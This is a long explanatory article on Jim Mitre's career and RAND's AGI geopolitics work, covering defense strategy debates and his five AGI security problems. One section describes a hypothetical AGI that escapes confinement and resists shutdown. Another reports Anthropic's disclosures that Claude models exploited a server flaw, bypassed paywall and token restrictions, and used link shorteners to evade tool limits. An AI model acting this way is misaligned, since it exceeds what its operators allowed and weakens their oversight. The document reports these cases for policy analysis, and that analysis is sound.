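# Jim Mitre and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI

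## Mitre's career and his role at RAND

Jim Mitre is an American defense strategist. Since January 12, 2026, he has been chief research officer of RAND, a nonprofit that does policy research for governments and other clients. He previously ran RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, home of the research program now called the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Earlier, he spent more than a decade at the US Department of Defense, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The Pentagon uses this document to set its priorities and identify the kinds of war the armed forces must be ready to fight.

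People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many ways. Mitre usually writes about it with Joel Predd, a RAND engineer. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the essay that opened the program's newsletter, they use the term for human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks. A machine that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. They give no test for AGI and call the threshold unknown and perhaps unknowable. They consider AI that matches or exceeds human abilities technically credible, but do not predict when, or whether, it will arrive. In June 2025, Mitre gave a talk on the security problems AGI raises, hosted by SMA, an analysis program that serves the US military. According to SMA's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he compared AGI to a team of geniuses working in tandem.

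### Counterterrorism, Kabul and the planning scenarios

Mitre earned a business degree from the University of Michigan in 2000 and a law degree from the University of Virginia in 2006. At the start of his career he co-founded the SITE Institute, a private organization that researched terrorism. He joined the Pentagon in 2007 as a Presidential Management Fellow, through a federal program that recruits people with graduate degrees and rotates them between offices. As a fellow he worked on Afghan and African affairs in the Pentagon's policy office, in the political-military section of the US embassy in Kabul, at a military liaison office in Nairobi, and for the officials who manage foreign aid and the defense budget. *Jim Mitre* (2018), a biography that the Institute for Corean-American Studies (ICAS) published while he was still in government, has the fullest list of his early jobs.

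Two later jobs were closer to his work at RAND. In one he worked on "posture", or where the United States keeps its forces and bases abroad, and led the development of the department's approach to Asia, Europe and the Middle East. In the other, as director for analysis, he developed defense planning scenarios and assessed how future forces would perform.

A planning scenario is a plausible and important future war that the military uses to decide what to buy, how to train and where to put its forces. Colby and Mitre (2020) explain the method in *Why the Pentagon Should Focus on Taiwan*. Planners fix an adversary, an objective and a set of constraints. They then test different forces and ways of fighting in the same war to see whether each would reach the objective, how long it would take and what it would cost. The choice of war largely determines what kind of force planners favor, since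 a force built for the Middle East would look very different from one built for the western Pacific. The armed services therefore have a reason to argue over the choice. A service that wants to keep its existing ships or aircraft will readily plan for an easier war in which they still do well.

Colby and Mitre proposed planning for the hardest war that matters, which they took to be a Chinese attack on Taiwan. US forces would only have to stop China from dominating the waters around the island, rather than dominate those waters themselves. They argued that a force able to do this less than 100 miles off the Chinese coast could probably also defend Japan, Australia or the Philippines. The argument is persuasive for similar wars but weaker for threats such as paramilitary infiltration, against which the ability to sink an invasion fleet is of little use.

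### The 2018 National Defense Strategy

Elbridge Colby, then deputy assistant secretary of defense for strategy and force development, led the team that wrote the strategy, and Mitre was its executive director. In the *January Message to the DoD Team*, Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, thanked Mitre and two colleagues, Chris Dougherty and Lieutenant Colonel "Buzz" Phillips, for seven months of work on the language of the classified document. During that time, they also coordinated with the White House to align the Pentagon's strategy with the president's broader National Security Strategy.

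Negotiating the strategy took a long time. Colby (2019), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, said that Defense Secretary James Mattis met the team repeatedly for long sessions and made the hardest choices himself. Offices across the department commented on the drafts, and the Air Force secretary remembered one numbered around sixty-six. Outside experts challenged the text several times to find its weak points, and the team drew on wargames. Colby said the strategy reflected the leadership's judgments, so it would be a mistake to read it as a statement of Mitre's personal views, though he helped write it and defended its central choice in print.

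By October 2018 Mitre was acting deputy assistant secretary of defense, Colby's old post. SMA gives this title correctly, but ICAS printed it as "Acting Deputy Secretary of Defense", which is the second most senior position in the Pentagon.

The public version of the strategy, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), replaced terrorism with competition between states as the primary American concern and ranked China and Russia ahead of North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups. Artificial intelligence had a modest place in it. The department promised to invest broadly in military uses of autonomy and machine learning under one of eight headings for modernization, alongside missile defense and logistics. The summary treated AI as a means to military advantage. It did not mention the idea that AI might upset relations between states, which is the premise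 of Mitre's later work at RAND.

The more contentious change concerned the number of wars the military should plan for. Every defense review includes a force planning construct, which states how many conflicts, and of what kind, the military must be able to handle. Since the end of the Cold War the standard had been two regional wars at about the same time, for example against Iraq and North Korea. Under the 2018 strategy, the fully mobilized force would instead defeat aggression by one major power in wartime, while deterring opportunistic aggression elsewhere and disrupting imminent threats from terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Explaining the choice in *The Washington Quarterly* that year, Mitre wrote that the Pentagon was moving away from planning for "two simultaneous major wars, in separate theaters against mid-tier enemies".

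A single war against China or Russia is in some ways the more demanding standard. The United States spent months building up an overwhelming force in the region before it attacked Iraq in January 1991. Colby told the senators that China and Russia had studied that model closely and could defeat it by moving quickly. They could seize Taiwan or a Baltic state, extend their defenses over it, and leave Washington to decide whether retaking it was worth it. The strategy called for forces in place, or within reach, that could blunt such an attack from its first hours, and larger forces that would arrive later to defeat it. Colby therefore put the quality of forces ahead of their number. He thought the ability to fight a second war was good to have, but less important than winning the first.

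Critics thought the one-war standard too risky. In *One War Is Not Enough*, the defense scholars Brands and Montgomery (2020) accepted much of the reasoning behind it. They agreed that a war with either great power would absorb most of America's combat strength and the ships and aircraft needed to move it, and that a blunt standard might push a slow bureaucracy into buying different weapons. But they worried that a rival could see American forces tied down in one region and strike in another. They doubted that a quick victory in the first war would deter others, because even a victory over a capable state would involve losses of people and equipment that take years to replace. They also thought it dangerous to postpone the second war, because the second aggressor would have time to dig in. If the first war were against Iran and the second against China, the United States would be postponing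 the more important one.

Mitre's position was more qualified than the label "one-war standard" suggests. *US Defense Policy and Strategic Guidance for a Multi-Theater Military*, a later chapter from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes his article at greater length. In the quoted passages, he writes that giving priority to a great-power war "does not remove the necessity to deter an opportunistic aggressor", and that having enough forces for a few narrow scenarios can no longer be the department's main measure, since forces must succeed across a wider range of conditions. This answers the charge that he and his colleagues forgot about the second war, but not the chapter's complaint that neither the 2018 strategy nor its 2022 successor specified which forces would do the deterring. The critics seem to be right on that point, since the public summary includes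 the task of deterrence but not the means. The debate continued in June 2025, when Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, criticized several proposals to bring back the two-war standard and pointed to the size of the national debt.

### Govini, a second spell in government, and RAND

By October 2020 Mitre had left the Pentagon and was chief strategy officer at Govini, a company that analyzes data for national security clients. He then returned to government as senior advisor for data and artificial intelligence to the deputy secretary of defense. This was the first post in his official biographies with AI in its title, after many years of work on forces, bases and war plans.

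At RAND, he first directed the International Security and Defense Policy Program, part of the National Security Research Division. RAND's biographies of him do not include the date he started in that role. He then became the first vice president and director of Global and Emerging Risks, a division that studies advanced AI, biological threats, climate change and competition between major powers. He held that position in June 2025, when he gave the SMA talk. RAND (2026) announced his promotion to senior vice president and chief research officer on January 8, 2026, and it took effect four days later.

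The new job covers far more than AGI. Mitre leads RAND's research in the United States, sets its priorities and is responsible for its quality and independence. According to RAND's advertisement for the post, *Senior Vice President and Chief Research Officer*, the holder reports to the president and oversees seven research divisions and the hiring and training of research staff. Global and Emerging Risks is one of the seven, so Mitre still oversees the AGI work, through two layers of management.

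One of those layers is Matan Chorev, who succeeded Mitre at the division. RAND (2026) announced his appointment on March 12, 2026, effective immediately. Chorev had been the division's deputy director since March 2025, and before that was second in command of the State Department's policy planning staff. *Leadership*, RAND's list of its senior managers, shows both men in their current posts.

### From initiative to center

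The AGI program began in December 2023 as the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which studied how the US government should respond if AGI emerged. Mitre and Predd write that "we launched" it, but the passage opens with "At RAND, we", so "we" may refer to the organization as much as to the two of them. In September 2025 the initiative was still part of the RAND Technology and Security Policy Center, according to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that the initiative commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania.

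The program's name probably changed between late November 2025 and March 12, 2026, around the time that Mitre moved to his new job. *The geopolitics of AGI*, ThreatBeat's notice for a webinar that Mitre and Predd gave on November 20, uses the word "initiative". *The Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd, 2026), the page on which RAND published the recording on February 19, also uses it, but that page repeats the notice almost word for word and may have kept an old name. On March 12, in the announcement of Chorev's appointment, RAND listed a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence among the division's units. The program had also gone from being a project inside another center to being a center of its own.

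Joel Predd is the center's director, according to RAND's page about the division. He has worked at RAND since 2006 and earlier directed its Acquisition and Technology Policy Center, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk at Harvard, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The associate director is Emma Borden. Like Mitre, she came from the Pentagon's policy office. Her posts there between 2021 and 2025 included principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia, according to RAND's *Emma Borden*. None of RAND's published accounts of Mitre's career lists him as director of the initiative or the center. He headed the division above the center, wrote several of the center's founding texts with Predd and spoke for it in public.

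The center chooses its own subjects and does not work under a government contract. Its money comes from RAND's operating income and from donors, who have no influence over findings, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The division's supporters include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Both are prominent funders of work on the dangers of advanced AI.

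## The five security problems Mitre says AGI raises

Mitre and Predd published the RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* in February 2025. The five problems they say AGI could create are wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts able to make dangerous weapons, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability. A month later Mitre condensed the paper into written testimony for a Senate subcommittee, which he gave in his own name, not RAND's. He qualified almost every claim with "might" or "could" and gave no probabilities.

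*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published in the same month as the testimony, lists three threats: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Mitre and Predd cover all three, but they split up the dangers from rival states and treat the race for AGI as a separate problem. The separation is useful because a race could lead to war even if nobody ever built AGI.

### What each problem involves

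A wonder weapon is a military capability that appears suddenly and gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy cannot strike back in cyberspace. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the other side's weapons before it can use them. Fear of retaliation helps keep states from attacking each other, so a state that no longer had to fear it would have a reason to strike early.

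The victim of such a strike might still have nuclear weapons. In the collection RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, Mitre's cyber weapon would be decisive in a narrower sense than its name suggests. In his June 2025 talk, Mitre mentioned another candidate, a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. According to SMA's summary, no such tools existed at the time.

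Systemic shifts would be slower and would not depend on any single weapon. As many militaries adopted AGI at scale, what decides wars could change. Mitre names three contests that AGI might tip: hiders versus finders, precision versus mass, and centralized versus decentralized command. Submarines and mobile missile launchers, for instance, survive because they are hard to find. If AGI could work out their positions from scattered sensor data, countries that rely on hiding would lose some protection. If it proved better at making decoys, hiders would gain the advantage. Mitre does not predict which side would gain in any of the three.

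Empowered nonexperts are individuals and small groups who could use AGI to make a dangerous weapon. Mitre imagines AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains the steps and fits them to the learner's situation. Plenty of dangerous information is already public, but a novice may not understand it or know which parts matter. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but argues that related technologies are making the practical work easier and that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, might do some of it themselves.

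An artificial entity, in Mitre's sense, is an AGI that does something nobody wanted, whereas a malicious mentor does what its user wants. He describes an AGI with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box" and act across the internet without human control. It might be misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its designers or operators did not intend. In the extreme case, humans lose control of it. Even without any hostility toward people, a system pursuing an objective has a reason to resist being turned off, because it cannot reach the objective once it is off.

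Instability, the last problem, could arise before AGI exists. Mitre worries that governments and companies will race to build it, and that a government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead may build up its arms or attack first, even if it is wrong. Such beliefs could easily be wrong. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, points out that AGI's arrival may be neither a distinct event nor an observable one. A trained model leaves nothing comparable to the radioactive debris that allowed American aircraft to detect the first Soviet atomic bomb test.

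### One million programmers

Mitre opened his spoken testimony with a hypothetical that also appears near the start of the written version. In it, a leading AI company announces in the next few years that its forthcoming model can produce the equivalent of a million computer programmers at the touch of a button, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre asked what the US government would do. He named one consequence, a large disruption of the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace. He did not apply the example to each of his five problems, so the applications that follow go beyond his testimony.

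A government could set the programmers to search a rival's networks for unknown flaws. If they found enough, and the government could exploit them all at once, it would have something like the splendid first cyber strike. The government could also have the programmers repair its own software, and the rival could do the same once it had a similar model. The weapon would therefore be decisive only while the programmers could find flaws faster than the rival could repair them.

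Some years later, several countries might have such models. The advantage would then go to armed forces that could quickly put new software into their drones, radars and supply systems. A military that took three years to approve an update would gain little, even if its own country had built the model.

The company might also sell access to the public. A customer who had never written a program could then ask for malware. Mitre concedes that there is a gap between knowing how to make a weapon of mass destruction and building one, but the gap would be very small for malware, which needs no laboratory or rare materials.

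The million programmers would also be copies of one model, working faster than people could check them. If the model tended to ignore its instructions in certain situations, every copy would too. The copies would have the skills needed to get out of a restricted computer system.

Officials in Beijing would read the announcement without knowing whether it was true or whether the Pentagon already had the model. They could try to steal the model, sabotage the data centers that run it, or rush their own project with fewer safety checks. Any of these dangerous responses would be possible even if the company had exaggerated.

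### When progress on one problem worsens another

In his June talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems may undermine progress on others. SMA's summary gives no example, but the hypothetical provides one. Suppose Washington most fears that China will get a wonder weapon first, so it tells the company to cut six months of safety testing, classifies the model and gives it to a small team of military hackers.

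The United States is now more likely to be first, and criminals cannot access the model. But shorter testing makes a dangerous tendency more likely to go unnoticed. Classification keeps the model from allies and most of the American armed forces, who would have to learn to use it for the balance of power to shift in their favor. Beijing can see only that the company has gone quiet, and has reason to assume the worst. Releasing the model widely would speed up adoption and leave Beijing less to guess about, but it would also give anyone with an account access to the malicious mentor.

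A RAND team has built a mathematical model of part of this dilemma. In it, states decide whether to speed up AGI development by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against perceived risks that include uncontrolled AI, misuse by nonexperts and conflict between great powers. The results suggest that the incentives will keep favoring speed. The team acknowledges that the model leaves out much of the real race's complexity. It also describes what states have reason to do, which may not be what is good for them.

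Some measures would ease several problems at once, so not every measure involves a trade-off. Repairing widely used software makes a first cyber strike harder and limits the damage an amateur can do. It also gives a rival less reason to panic about falling behind, as long as the rival's own systems are repaired too. Mitre's RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, is itself a serious risk to the United States. During the Cold War, the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller borrow this idea and propose making the AI industry more resilient, since a state that can ride out an attack has less need to be first.

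### Being first and adopting well

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts suggest different priorities. A state worried about wonder weapons should try to develop them first. For systemic shifts, Mitre points to a finding that being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough. He cites *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later edited the Pennsylvania collection with him and others. Britain, for example, was the first to send tanks into battle, in 1916, but Germany used them to far greater effect in 1940.

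AGI could produce a wonder weapon, a systemic shift, or one followed by the other, but preparations for the two compete for money and attention. A government that expects a wonder weapon will favor secrecy and put its best people and chips into one project. A government that expects a systemic shift will spend more on training, networks and faster purchasing, and will want many units to experiment.

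The choice depends on how long a lead would last and what the leader could do with it. If a three-month lead were enough to disable a rival's forces for good, the rival would have no chance to adopt the technology. If the rival could recover and build its own system, the outcome would depend on adoption. Horowitz's history cannot settle the matter, because a wonder weapon would by definition be an exception to the usual pattern, but it does put the burden of proof on people who expect one. The atomic bomb, the nearest precedent, gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, during which it could not simply dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

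SMA's summary of the June talk blurs the distinction between the two problems. It describes a systemic shift as a country gaining a decisive advantage as the "first adopter", which makes speed the key to both. The wording may be SMA's, since the testimony distinguishes them. A July paper (RAND, 2026) separates them further by describing national competition in AI as a pentathlon. The race to develop AGI is one event, and using AI for military power and adopting it across the economy are others. On that view, a country could come second in developing AGI and still do well overall.

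### Software flaws and the cyber weapon

Since Mitre testified, AI has become much better at the kind of work his cyber example describes. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software flaws for the year by November 13, 2026. A separate tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's program for finding flaws, Glasswing, accounted for 442 of them, or about half a percent. The rest came from many researchers and companies, so the ability to find flaws with AI is already widespread and no single state has a monopoly on it.

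The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, according to VulnCheck. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, applying that share to the figures above would mean roughly 1,400 exploited flaws this year, compared with about 670 last year. Google's much narrower count has also risen, by about two-thirds on a monthly basis. Its analysts found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

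Google's analysts attribute the increase to attackers rapidly weaponizing high-risk flaws, not to a flood of attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. They think attackers may be using AI to find a flaw by comparing a program before and after it was patched, then attacking users who have not installed the patch. Defenders have also gained. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

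All this looks more like a gradual change in the balance between attack and defense than the sudden arrival of a decisive weapon. But such a weapon might not show up in public records, because a state preparing a first cyber strike would keep the flaws it found secret.

### A laboratory test of the malicious mentor

The best public evidence on nonexperts comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a stand-in virus. Half the participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. Nobody taught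 either group how to do the work.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task, mistakes that a novice would find hard to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it less useful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. These results support Mitre's concession that there is a gap between knowing how to build something and building it.

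The trial's results are weaker evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, though the range includes no benefit.

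The trial was easier than building a weapon in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a complete project. But it was harder in that they had to do all the manual work themselves, without the agents or automated equipment that Mitre thinks could lower the barriers. The models date from the summer of 2025 and AI has advanced a great deal since, so Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. A biology trial is also weak evidence about malware, which involves no manual work.

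### Models acting on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of cases in which its Claude models acted on outside systems in ways that nobody intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case a model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

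These actions reached systems outside the company and were misaligned in Mitre's sense, since they went against what the operators intended. They fall well short of the artificial entity he describes, because none of the four kinds of behavior involved a model resisting being turned off, and people could still restrict what the models did. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic itself judged the harm minimal, and it withheld some details to protect the organizations involved.

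Anthropic considers two sets of incidents it disclosed earlier in the year more serious. In the cases it reported in July, its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mitre imagined an AI clever enough to escape its confinement, but the July cases involved a human mistake, which is more ordinary and probably easier to repeat.

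## Why Mitre wants the government to plan early, and what he asked of it

Mitre argues that the government should start planning for AGI now because AGI is plausible, its consequences would be profound, and nobody knows when it will come. He does not predict that any of the five problems will happen, but he warns that if the government wrongly assumes AGI will never come, officials will have to make urgent decisions about something they have not thought through.

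The step about guessing wrong comes from the newsletter essay, in which Mitre and Predd warn of being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". The argument does not require AGI to be likely, which makes it hard to refute. But similar reasoning could support planning for almost any conceivable disaster, so the case for planning depends largely on how plausible AGI is and how much the planning costs.

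### Claims that AGI has arrived

Mitre testified to the Senate in March 2025. AGI became harder to dismiss as distant speculation in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Both men's companies profit from enthusiasm about AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one.

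The scores the society collected are impressive but uneven. Astra got 97.6 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs that test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

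Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's models. Mitre's definition excludes the first language models, which had broad abilities but performed well below human level. Whether Astra meets his definition is debatable.

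The argument over Astra is enough to support Mitre's case, because he only needs AGI to be a credible possibility. People who disagree about whether it is already here mostly accept that. The September statements make it harder to defend the idea of a "moment" when AGI arrives. A government that waited for experts to agree that the moment had come could wait indefinitely. And if Huang is right, AGI arrived without a visible splendid first cyber strike, which would suggest that the consequences depend heavily on what people do with the models, and not only on crossing a threshold.

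### Whether the term is too vague to plan around

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender reject the whole framing, calling AGI a "vague signifier" that does not refer to any particular imminent technology. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at most paid work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition.

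They also argue that the promise of AGI helps companies win public money and escape regulation, and they point to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had passed. If they are right, officials who plan for AGI may end up planning for whatever version of it suits the companies.

They described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words and treated the idea of AI doing science on its own as hype. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that part of their case, though their point about definitions has held up much better.

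Mitre's partial answer is that the government can plan around abilities instead of the term "AGI". It could test whether a model matches a million expert programmers without deciding whether the model is AGI, and restate each of his five problems without using the term. The objection still applies when a law or a budget depends on the term, because companies and agencies will then have a reason to stretch its meaning.

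Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that federal agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which some experts call more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, though its mission stayed the same (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. If officials use the term for ordinary software, they will find it harder to discuss the systems that Mitre wants them to prepare for.

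### Large consequences at an unknown date

Mitre accepts that systemic shifts from AGI would be slow. But even a slow change can hurt an organization that starts late, so the normal cycle of defense reviews might not be enough if the consequences are profound. He told the Senate that companies making better use of AI were outcompeting the others, and that he expected the same of armed forces. He offered this as an analogy and gave no figures.

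Uncertainty about timing can also be a reason not to plan early. Officials who don't know when a technology will arrive or what form it will take may prepare for the wrong thing, and a plan written around the models of early 2025 would already look dated. The best reply is that contingency plans are easy to revise, and much of their value lies in settling who decides and who calls whom. Defense planning, Mitre's former field, offers some support, since the Pentagon plans for a war over Taiwan without knowing whether or when one will come. But its planners know much more about Taiwan and invasion fleets than about AGI.

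Secure software, skilled staff and good testing make up much of what Mitre asked for, and they would be useful in almost any future, so the government can pursue them without assuming that AGI will come. But officials would still have to decide in advance who may order a company to shut down a model, and what Washington should tell Beijing if an American system escaped control.

### Whether planning feeds the race

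Official American planning for AGI could worsen the instability that Mitre fears, since Chinese officials would struggle to tell a defensive plan from a bid for dominance. Mitre's own advice is open to this objection, because he told the senators that the government should look for possible routes to a wonder weapon, and a worried rival would expect the Pentagon to be doing that.

The objection is much weaker against other kinds of planning. A procedure for dealing with an AI system that has escaped human control threatens nobody, and Washington could even share it with Beijing. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, already talks openly about a race. In January 2026 it issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*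 quotes the strategy's statement that "this transformation is a race". Compared with such statements, a plan for emergencies would probably add little to Chinese fears.

Even so, planning for AGI can turn into planning to build it. In June 2026 Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the Pentagon in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Under the initiative, the Pentagon would run crisis exercises and write response plans that cover coordination with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. It would also assess the value of its own centralized, highly secure project to develop AGI. News of a secret military project could start a crisis, though the exercises could make one less dangerous.

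### The Senate hearing of March 25, 2025

Mitre made his case at a public hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. It lasted about an hour, and only two senators attended, the Republican chairman, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and the senior Democrat, Jacky Rosen of Nevada. According to the official transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the hearing was about how the military could use AI in cyberspace. The other witnesses, Dan Tadross of Scale AI and David Ferris of Cohere, worked for companies that sell AI to governments. They mostly discussed data, purchasing rules and the practical use of existing models, while Mitre devoted his statement to AGI.

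In his written testimony, Mitre urged the national security community to plan for AGI but listed no actions. He made his recommendations in reply to Rounds, who said that the United States could not slow down without falling behind and asked how it could keep the dangers in mind. Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that the country should stay at the forefront of AI. He then recommended that officials learn what current models can do, because private companies build them and a sudden advance could otherwise take the government by surprise. He wanted the military to experiment with possible uses, which would require enough computing power, suitable networks, and access to the models for the people who would use them. He also wanted plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise that puts China ahead.

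This advice is modest, since Mitre did not name a budget, an agency or a new law. Anyone who favors military AI could support the first two recommendations, and only the contingency plans depend much on taking AGI seriously. He also accepted Rounds' premise that slowing down was not an option, although he had warned minutes earlier that the race could trigger a conflict. Neither senator asked him about that warning.

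Rosen asked how to design guardrails and benchmarks, meaning limits on AI and tests of what it can do, without stifling innovation. Mitre strongly supported benchmarks because companies release models "with no user manual". He wanted tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or help a nonexpert design a biological weapon. He left it to the government to decide whether to regulate if such tests found a danger. That was consistent with his role as a researcher, but it left the harder part of Rosen's question, how to design guardrails, unanswered. Tadross and Ferris warned that models can score well on public benchmarks because they were trained on the questions. Tests meant to give early warning would therefore have to use questions that were not in the models' training data.

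Rounds also asked about weapons that act without a person approving each decision, such as ship defenses that have less than a minute to stop a missile. Mitre said the military wants weapons that work, but that greater dependence on AI could create new vulnerabilities. He suggested that the Pentagon consider whether it needs kill switches, and whether it could cut a model off from certain applications if the model began acting beyond its intended limits. A kill switch makes sense for a weapon that malfunctions, but it is less reassuring in a loss of control, because the system would be trying to defeat it.

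Mitre's sharpest criticism was that the Pentagon was failing to anticipate what AI might do in two to five years. He agreed with the other witnesses about existing AI, but thought the department needed to work closely with the people building the most advanced models to understand what was coming. Rounds asked whether government and industry had a regular place to exchange questions and ideas. Nobody answered at first, then Mitre said they did not, at least "not in a structured and systematic way". He wanted constant communication, including in settings where people with security clearances could discuss sensitive matters, and cited the surprise caused by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ferris agreed that contacts were unstructured, and said that was why companies kept people like him, who know whom to approach. Tadross thought Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, had come closest to what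 Rounds described.

The Washington Times (2025) covered only part of Mitre's testimony. Its story, which drew on his written text, opened with a warning about AI "wonder weapons" and attributed it to RAND, although Mitre had testified in his own name. The story also covered the balance of power and AI systems that escape control, but it left out his warnings about nonexperts, the danger of a race and all three recommendations.

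### The 2026 National Defense Strategy

Mitre closed his statement by offering the five problems as a rubric for judging how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. The Pentagon published that strategy in January 2026, and by his measure it does poorly. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) never mentions AGI and mentions artificial intelligence only once, as an example of new technology that could help the country produce more weapons. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS described this as "for factories, not warfighting" in DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026). According to the same article, the 2018 strategy, which Mitre helped write, referred to technology more than 20 times, and its 2022 successor did so more than 70 times.

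Some of the strategy's commitments would still help with the problems he raises. It promises stronger cyber defenses for the military and certain civilian targets, which would make a first cyber strike harder. It also calls for broader communication with China's armed forces to reduce the risk of escalation, and those contacts would help in a crisis over AI. But it does not discuss amateurs who use AI to make weapons, systems that escape human control, or how AI might change what wins wars.

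The department's leaders evidently did not make AGI one of their headline defense priorities, but they may have been planning for it elsewhere. KCSI explains that the public document is only the unclassified summary of a longer classified strategy. The department had also issued a separate AI strategy two weeks earlier.

### The steering committee in the fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress went further than the Pentagon's public strategy. On July 31, 2025, four months after the hearing, Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. It defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, which is close to how Mitre uses the term.

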